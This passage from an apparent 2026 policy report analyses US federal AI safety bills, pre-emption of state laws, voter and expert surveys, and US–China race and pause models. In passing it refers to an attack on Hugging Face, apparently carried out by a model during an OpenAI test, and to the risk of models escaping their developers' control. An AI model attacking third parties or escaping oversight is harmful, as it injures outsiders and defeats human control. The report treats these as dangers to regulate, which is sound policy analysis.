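- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control.
- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown.
- John Kennedy also proposed a kill switch, but one that companies would control. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block.

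Kennedy told Everett and Gold that he thought a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the negotiators still lacked bipartisan agreement. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord later that day, so it cannot have caused the standstill, though it may have given reluctant Republicans another reason to wait.

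### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

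Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government would have to prove the danger to a court. The draft would also override some state laws, but according to the same article, Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

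Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks the company's business interests shaped it. Hashim adds that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. That is true if the courts would uphold the power the government claimed when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable. The draft would give the government a legally more secure power, but the government could seldom use it, because few dangers can be proven imminent before a model is released.

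The draft would have made an order like the June one much harder to issue, which was obviously in Anthropic's interest. It is also consistent with a wish to escape state laws. But a company that cared only about avoiding costs would have little reason to propose outside evaluation and a power to block its own products, unless it expected something stricter. The draft was not a secret change of position either, since Anthropic said it contained proposals the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June.

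OpenAI's record is also mixed. In 2023 it publicly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund the network that attacked Bores for his work on regulation, although Brockman's donations are not company policy. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once fought. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

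There is less evidence that the large developers want to burden small ones. Lehane's proposed requirements would exempt small developers, and the FRONTIER Act reserved its heavier duties for companies that had spent $1 billion. A large company trying to keep out start-ups would want lower thresholds. Large companies could still benefit, though, if the rules made it harder for mid-sized rivals to reach the frontier.

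### Pre-emption as the price of a federal law

Pre-emption is the main thing Congress can offer AI companies in return for accepting federal rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that state laws cost a developer $6 million a year and a federal law would cost $8 million. The developer will oppose the federal law if it has to obey both. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer pays only $2 million more, and it may accept that to avoid stricter state laws in future. If the replacement costs only $4 million, the developer saves $2 million a year, but the public may lose protection.

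Each new state proposal, such as California's SB 27, makes pre-emption more valuable to companies, so even weak state laws strengthen the position of people who want a federal law. The Trump administration tried to give companies pre-emption without asking for anything in return. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome, but the effort stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

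The scope of pre-emption matters as much as its duration. The June draft covered only laws on developing models, so states could still have regulated how people use them. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that laws of general application would also have survived. These probably include the public nuisance law that California is using against OpenAI. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois were at risk. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, while Roll Call found no such distinction in the text. The FRONTIER Act narrowed pre-emption to three functions.

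Supporters of pre-emption argue that a company should not have to follow fifty versions of the same rule. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for this reason in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. The problem is still mostly hypothetical, because the three existing state laws are similar enough for one framework to satisfy them all. It would become real if California and another state set different limits on how much computing power a company could use for AI research, since a developer cannot train a separate model for each state.

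Opponents fear that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker and never revisit it. Twenty organisations, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asks for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states can exceed. Such a floor would give companies no relief from state laws, which removes their main reason to support the bill.

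### Three bills in December

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main bills under consideration in early December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
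| Approval power | Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Limits on speed | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities, or in the resources used to develop models | No direct limit | No direct limit |
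| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act does, and its evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, seems to be the kind of harm this rule is meant to cover.

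In Gan's model, the limit on speed is the most important difference between the bills. Requiring approval before release can delay a product, but the developer can keep training its next model while it waits. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator slow that research directly. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill permits such limits but does not impose them, so its effect would depend on who ran the agency.

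The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of it would not apply until December 2028. Gan's main case assumes that takeoff would also take 18 months, so a sensible amount of time for writing rules could be as long as the period they are meant to cover.

The sponsors left out pre-emption, perhaps because the summer's attacks had made it harder to argue for weakening state laws, safety groups had united against the trade, and Democrats had just won Congress. Some Republicans also want states to keep their powers. Maloy said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

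However, the change has so far left the revised bill without the formal support of Obernolte, who co-wrote the first FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. The December bills offer a better test of the companies' motives than anything before them. A developer that supports one of them is accepting federal limits without any relief from state laws, so its motive cannot be to escape those laws.

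### The case against the bills

Opponents worry about the cost to small companies. The cost of an audit or a compliance department does not shrink much with a company's size. If compliance cost $5 million a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on it. The first FRONTIER Act, though, would impose its heavier duties on that company only if it also spent an average of $333 million a year on AI development, and $5 million is 1.5 percent of that. The objection is stronger against duties that depend only on how much computing power a company used, because those duties could apply to a developer with no revenue.

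Others think it is too early to write rules. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then put some of the results into law and add consequences for companies that broke the rules. The idea has some merit, since a bad standard written into a statute could last for decades. The SAFE AI Act would let an agency update the standards, which would make a bad rule less likely to last but give the agency broad discretion. Johnson makes a similar case for waiting and adds that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China.

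The most serious objection is that officials with this discretion can withhold approval to punish a company for its political views. Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon did this to Anthropic. The MONITOR Act would give officials that opportunity with every advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would work inside the companies and see their unreleased models. The experiment in Gujarat supports making evaluators independent of the developers, but they could still depend on the White House.

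But the government already uses this power without a statute. Trump wrote in September, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" A law could limit that power by making the criteria public, setting a deadline for decisions and letting companies appeal, as the Senate draft would have done. Trahan argued that her bill would bring AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". Someone who fears the misuse of government power therefore has more reason to demand those limits than to prefer the present arrangement.

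### What a bill needs to pass

Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a safety law will almost certainly need Republican support. It will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

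Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. The Republicans who negotiated seriously in 2026, Obernolte in the House and Thune and Cruz in the Senate, all worked on bills that would override state laws. Democrats may therefore have to offer some pre-emption of state law again to pass a law before 2029. A narrow version could replace only the state rules that a federal rule duplicates, and it could expire after a few years so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

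## What surveys of voters and experts show

Polls show fairly reliably that most of the public wants AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules, and the legislators who vote on these bills answer to that public. But polls measure what people say they prefer, not whether a rule would make models safer. Many poll sponsors also want to pass or block a law, and they choose the questions.

### How fast people want AI to move

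The AP-NORC Center, which has no stake in AI policy, is run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026 it polled 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

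In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sixty-eight percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. Majorities of both Democrats (80 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) said too little.

In other polls, between 50 and 63 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. The figure was 63 percent in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February 2026, and 57 percent in a March poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm. Both polls let people say they were not sure, and about 15 percent did. Excluding them raises the figures to 75 and 67 percent. A difference of a few points between two polls may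 therefore come from the answer options rather than a change in opinion.

Annenberg's poll measures change better, because most of the same people had also answered in February and March. The share saying "too little" was 65 percent then, so the rise to 68 percent could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same months, much too large a change to be chance. The interviews ended on July 19, days after the Hugging Face attack, so the poll captures little of the attack's effect on opinion.

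### When a question mentions a cost

Almost everyone prefers safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll whose one-page summary names no sponsor, asked likely voters whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, by the polling company Verasight, reports on a more demanding question, about a pause on "developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations are stronger. The question included the fact that some experts had proposed the idea, but no reason to reject it.

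Two polls mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which respondents chose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes a poll in which the firm Change Research told voters that stricter regulation might cause the United States to lose its lead.

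| Poll | Sample and date | Cost mentioned | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 2026 | Less priority for innovation | 76% | 12% |
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | None | 67% | 16% |
| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Slower progress against China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Possible loss of the lead to China | A majority | A minority |

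The polls suggest that most voters will not drop their support for caution when someone mentions China, but they do not show that mentioning China increased support. Fox asked about developing AI carefully, a much milder proposal than the pause Verasight asked about. Nearly all of Fox's voters also picked a side, while 17 percent of Verasight's respondents were not sure. Among Verasight's respondents who had an opinion, 81 percent favoured the pause, about the same as Fox's result.

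That may be because most people do not put the contest with China first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

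The public appears more worried in an industry poll. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, found that 69 percent of 1,978 registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. But the question mentioned a possible threat to America's security and asked only whether people were concerned. Voters who are concerned about China can also want stricter rules.

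None of these trade-offs involved higher prices or delayed benefits, which might worry people more than China does. Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected good than harm, by 57 to 16 percent. Support for a pause could well be lower than Verasight found if the question said it would delay new treatments.

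In early December 2026, Transformer, a news site about AI policy, published its own poll. Hashim and colleagues report that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but give no percentages. Backing a slowdown could mean anything from making a speech to stopping companies from training new models, so the result is weak evidence that voters support any particular law.

### One national law or many state laws

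Polls on pre-emption seem to contradict each other. In a November 2025 TechNet poll, 75 percent of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes pre-emption, ran three polls between June and November 2025 and found overwhelming opposition to pre-emption in both parties. One of its reports put the margin at 3 to 1.

Annenberg's more neutral question helps explain this. In early 2026 it asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were not sure. Someone who wants the federal government to lead may still object to it stopping the states from regulating AI, especially before it has passed any rules itself. The three bills now in Congress would suit such a voter because they would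 create a federal regulator and leave stronger state laws in force.

A third of the public is unsure who should lead, so question wording and campaigns can probably each change many answers.

### Why a popular rule can fail

Many people want stricter rules, but few seem to base their vote on the issue. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that AI came last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose campaign for Congress had attracted a lot of AI money. He had good reason to want AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

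AI looks much more important when pollsters ask about it alone. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines the two, people who care only about jobs could say yes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42 percent of registered voters said that limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important or the most important issue to them. That is a strong result, but it concerns buildings near people's homes, not model testing.

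People who want more regulation also want different things from it. In Annenberg's polls, 69 percent expected AI to harm privacy, 61 percent children's safety online and 58 percent employment. Laws on these subjects need not apply to frontier models. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

A legislator can therefore lose more votes by supporting a popular law than by opposing it. Suppose 68 percent of a senator's supporters want more regulation, but only one in fifty of those would switch to another candidate over the issue. The senator would then lose about 1.4 percent of their supporters by voting against a safety law. If the law's opponents could turn away 2 percent with advertising like that used against Bores, the senator would lose more by voting for it.

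Parties often push a popular issue because it separates them from their opponents, but AI does little to separate them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. For *National AI Toplines* (2025), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters which of two outcomes worried them more about regulating AI, and then asked a similar question about regulating business in general. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 9 percentage points on AI, compared with 40 points on business.

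This agreement makes a bipartisan law easier to imagine, but it also means that neither party can expect to win many votes by passing one. Republican politicians risk especially little by not acting. Most Republican voters think the government has done too little, but in *Trump and AI* only 18 percent of them disapproved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 40 percent approved and 42 percent were not sure.

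The ranking of issues could change quickly. OpenAI's Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, predicts that AI will be the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. If he is right, opposing a safety law could hurt a politician much more than it did in 2026, particularly if a serious accident or large job losses came first.

### What 272 experts thought of the race

Voters seldom have time to study how competition affects safety, so researchers have also asked specialists. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in each round, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own.

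The experts considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. They rated how severe the harm from each would be by late 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, level with two other risks at the top of the list: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophe from competition if companies and governments took no new precautions (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6).

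In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the 16.6 percent is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. A loss of $100 billion is less than 6 percent of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, for much larger disasters.

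The choice of experts also affects the result. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, and people may specialise in a risk because they already think it serious. When everyone on the panel picked three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and the co-authors include Trout, who proposed compulsory insurance, Ziosi, who defended disclosure laws, and Han, who ran the online race game. The panel's judgement, though informed, is therefore not independent of the arguments for regulation.

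The experts were fairly hopeful about precautions. They thought "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by companies and governments would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, to about 7 percent. The chance of one from dangerous capabilities would fall by less than half, from 21.5 to 12 percent. The experts may think that racing is easier to control than the models' capabilities. But the study did not specify the precautions, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another a limit on speed, and these two policies have very different effects in Gan's model.

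The panel gave the developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies got similar ratings for most risks. One expert thought governments had "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies". The public and other affected people got only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Companies that supply chips and cloud computing got comparatively low ratings, even though a tax or limit on computing power would probably rely on them.

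The panel did not vote on remedies, but Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on others. They call the race a collective-action problem and doubt that voluntary action will be enough. Panelists also mentioned race pressure and first-mover advantage in their explanations. This shows that many specialists accept the economic argument for regulation, but not whether companies would behave as it implies.

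People inside the companies know more about that pressure than most outside experts do. But a petition like their 2026 statement on slowing down cannot show how common a view is, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign. Staff who think their employer is moving too fast may also hesitate to say so in public, while executives who want regulation have a commercial interest in how it turns out. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid much of the problem, especially with questions about particular decisions, such as whether their company had shortened a safety test because of a rival's release.

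## Whether one country's rules survive foreign competition

Congress can bind every American developer but not developers in China. Critics of AI rules therefore argue that a national rule only moves the race from companies to countries. If the United States makes its developers test for longer or train more slowly, some companies and investors may move to countries without the rule, and developers already there will gain customers and staff. If AI becomes as powerful as many in the industry expect, the country that builds it first may also gain a lasting military advantage. They expect legislators who foresee this to weaken the rule. If legislators don't, the critics argue, a less careful country will build the dangerous system anyway, and the world will be no safer. Leavy (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and sides with Trump, who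 wrote that whoever wins AI wins.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. If both countries have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, each scores 0. If one then pauses while the other advances to 12, the first scores −2 and the second scores 2. In this model, a country that pauses alone always loses security, partly because the formula leaves out the harm from an AI that escapes control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a different model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

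The objection combines two claims, that companies will leave and that foreign developers will catch up. Europe's experience is mainly relevant to the first, and China's to the second.

### Europe before and after the AI Act

Companies have held back AI products in Europe several times. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, almost four months later than in the United States, following questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until April 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. In 2024, after a dispute about training AI on its users' posts, Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could read images, citing unpredictable regulation.

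All three delays began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Data-protection and competition law were the more direct causes, though the coming Act may have made companies more cautious. A late launch also makes Europeans wait for a product without moving any research laboratory abroad, which is the loss at issue in the objection.

Europe attracts much less AI investment than the United States, but that gap is older than the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta were already ahead when the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and that the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for the United States. Data centres need cheap electricity and start-ups need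 capital, so Europe would probably trail even without the Act.

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government has concentrated on attracting American investment, according to Chatham House, a research institute in London. Yet no independent British company competes with the American leaders, and the country's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. This is a rough comparison based on one country, but the AI Act can hardly be the main reason Europe lacks a leading developer. The Act could still discourage a future one, as the GDPR seems to have discouraged some American investors.

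The claim that governments will weaken their rules has better support. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the largest models. They did so before anyone could measure whether companies were leaving. The Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

### The Brussels effect and the value of a market

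A large market gives its government some leverage over foreign companies. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue of $67 billion a year earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps 10 percent of its sales as profit. Its EU profit is about $1.3 billion a year. The company will accept an EU rule that costs $500 million a year but would rather leave than accept one that costs $2 billion.

The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, either because companies apply them everywhere or because other governments copy them. Chatham House finds that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI", since many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or toward deals with the United States and China. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses, like the EU's.

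Companies are most likely to apply a European rule worldwide when the rule changes the model itself. A developer that removes a dangerous capability to satisfy the EU has little reason to train a second model with that capability for everyone else. American companies that signed the EU's code of practice run safety tests for it on models they also sell elsewhere.

A rule about when or how a company may offer a product spreads less easily to other countries. Apple and Meta have withheld products from Europe while offering them elsewhere. If the EU required three more months of testing before release, a developer could launch in the United States first. Europeans would get the product later, but the risk from the American launch would remain.

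### China's rules and how far behind it is

Chinese developers face strict rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules are in some ways closer to licensing than any American statute, and Chinese companies have developed strong models under them.

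China's AI rules mostly control what a model tells the Chinese public. The 2023 rules exempt models that are not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a company's internal use of a dangerous model. A 2024 national framework discusses loss of control over AI but is not binding. A Chinese developer may therefore spend a lot on political censorship and little on preventing a catastrophe. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who broke off a remark about communism because he feared the censors would block it.

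Estimates of China's lag in AI vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* bases its four-month figure on a Mozilla report about models that anyone can download. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gave a lag of up to nine months.

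*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index grew from 4 points in January to 18 on December 8, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. New American models account for much of the recent change, since the best US score rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1. The index also began giving more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the widening since January comes from changes to the test.

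These figures don't show what would happen if American developers slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, staff and data from the progress they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If most of their progress comes from the United States, they would slow down when American developers did. Otherwise, they would keep going and overtake them.

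### Chips as leverage

The United States can also try to slow China down directly. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic credits export controls with helping democratic countries keep a large lead in computing power. The company would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but Huxiu also reports a large difference in computing power, citing an estimate that one leading American developer has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

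Chip controls have several weaknesses. Clark (2025), also of Anthropic, told a House committee that Chinese buyers had used loopholes and smuggled chips through third countries. Clark added that factories outside the United States make 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so the supply depends on a place that China claims. The US government has also loosened its own controls. In January 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which Amodei called "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

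Chip controls also do little about models that people have already downloaded, because users can run them on ordinary servers and remove their safeguards. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three American leaders, so stopping one Chinese developer would achieve little.

### Spending a lead on safety

A country that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work. Amodei argues that pacing could give developers time to make their models safer without the United States losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time a leading country might have. Its model assumes the same 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as Gan's model of competing companies, but adds a second country six months behind.

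The second country advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If u is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the country's own research, and its research speed stays constant, it catches up with a leader that stops in

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months.

With u at 3.9 and δ at 13.2 percent, the leader still has only 12 months before the follower catches up, twice the original lead. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to learn.

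The next table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. The follower races in every row but the last. The first column of figures assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff period, for example because it can then stop the other's dangerous systems. The second assumes that each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period.

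| Policy | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 80% | 99% |
| Leader raises safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Leader spends 5% on research into stronger models and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader limits the risk it runs each month | 97% | 99% |
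| Both pause for 24 months but continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

The critics are right about some rules in this model. The limit on monthly risk makes the world more dangerous because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period, letting the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. The near-halt that worked best for competing companies would let the follower overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. But requiring more safety research doesn't slow the leader, and it lowers the risk by 23 percentage points if the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, though it achieves almost nothing otherwise.

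Some safety requirements would help a country keep its lead. Better security against theft and distillation might halve diffusion, which would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is closer to what chip controls do, would lengthen it to only 13.3 months. California and the EU already require developers to address the security of their models.

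A government must also want to use its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead and use part of its lead to make AI safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that the Trump administration seeks dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would do what its makers intend. They also fear that China might start a war rather than let the United States reach superintelligence first.

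### A pause that both countries can check

Gan's second question is how long the two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each does best if it secretly advances while the other waits, but both prefer a joint pause to a race. The payoffs are illustrative:

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
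| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up racing. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, a cheat can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without catching every cheat. But each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than that.

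The agreement weakens over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret programme that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have less time to find it, so inspections must become more intensive and expensive. After 18.9 months in the main example, they cost more than the agreement is worth.

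| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause never starts |
| The countries need two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do equal safety research | 25.5 |
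| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause never starts |

Chip controls have mixed effects on such a deal. They limit the follower's computing power, which gives inspectors more time. But if they also make the leader more likely to win a race, the follower has less to gain from a pause. When the leader's share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 percent, the agreement ends after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, so the United States needs a threat to bring China to a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while seeking coordination with China, but coordination may be hard if the controls are what keep China second.

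The dates depend heavily on the game's assumptions. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and falling behind during the pause is a decisive loss, although in the main model the original leader would still finish first. The payoffs are also based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. With the full model's 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan's result that growing computing power shortens the time to respond is more reliable than any of these dates, and it is a problem for the AI Futures Project's proposal of a five-year pause.

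Real inspections would be harder than those in the model. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that expose confidential model weights to outsiders, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could credibly promise to hold back, lists technical problems that researchers must solve before countries can prove claims about their AI systems to each other. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make dangerous systems possible on widely available hardware.

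After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The next round of talks on AI risks and benefits was set for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The channel could help after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

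### How much depends on forecasts

Chinese developers are close enough behind that American companies probably could not pause for several years and stay ahead. This is an argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a rule that adds a month of testing or a larger safety budget, because even the low estimate of China's lag is four months.

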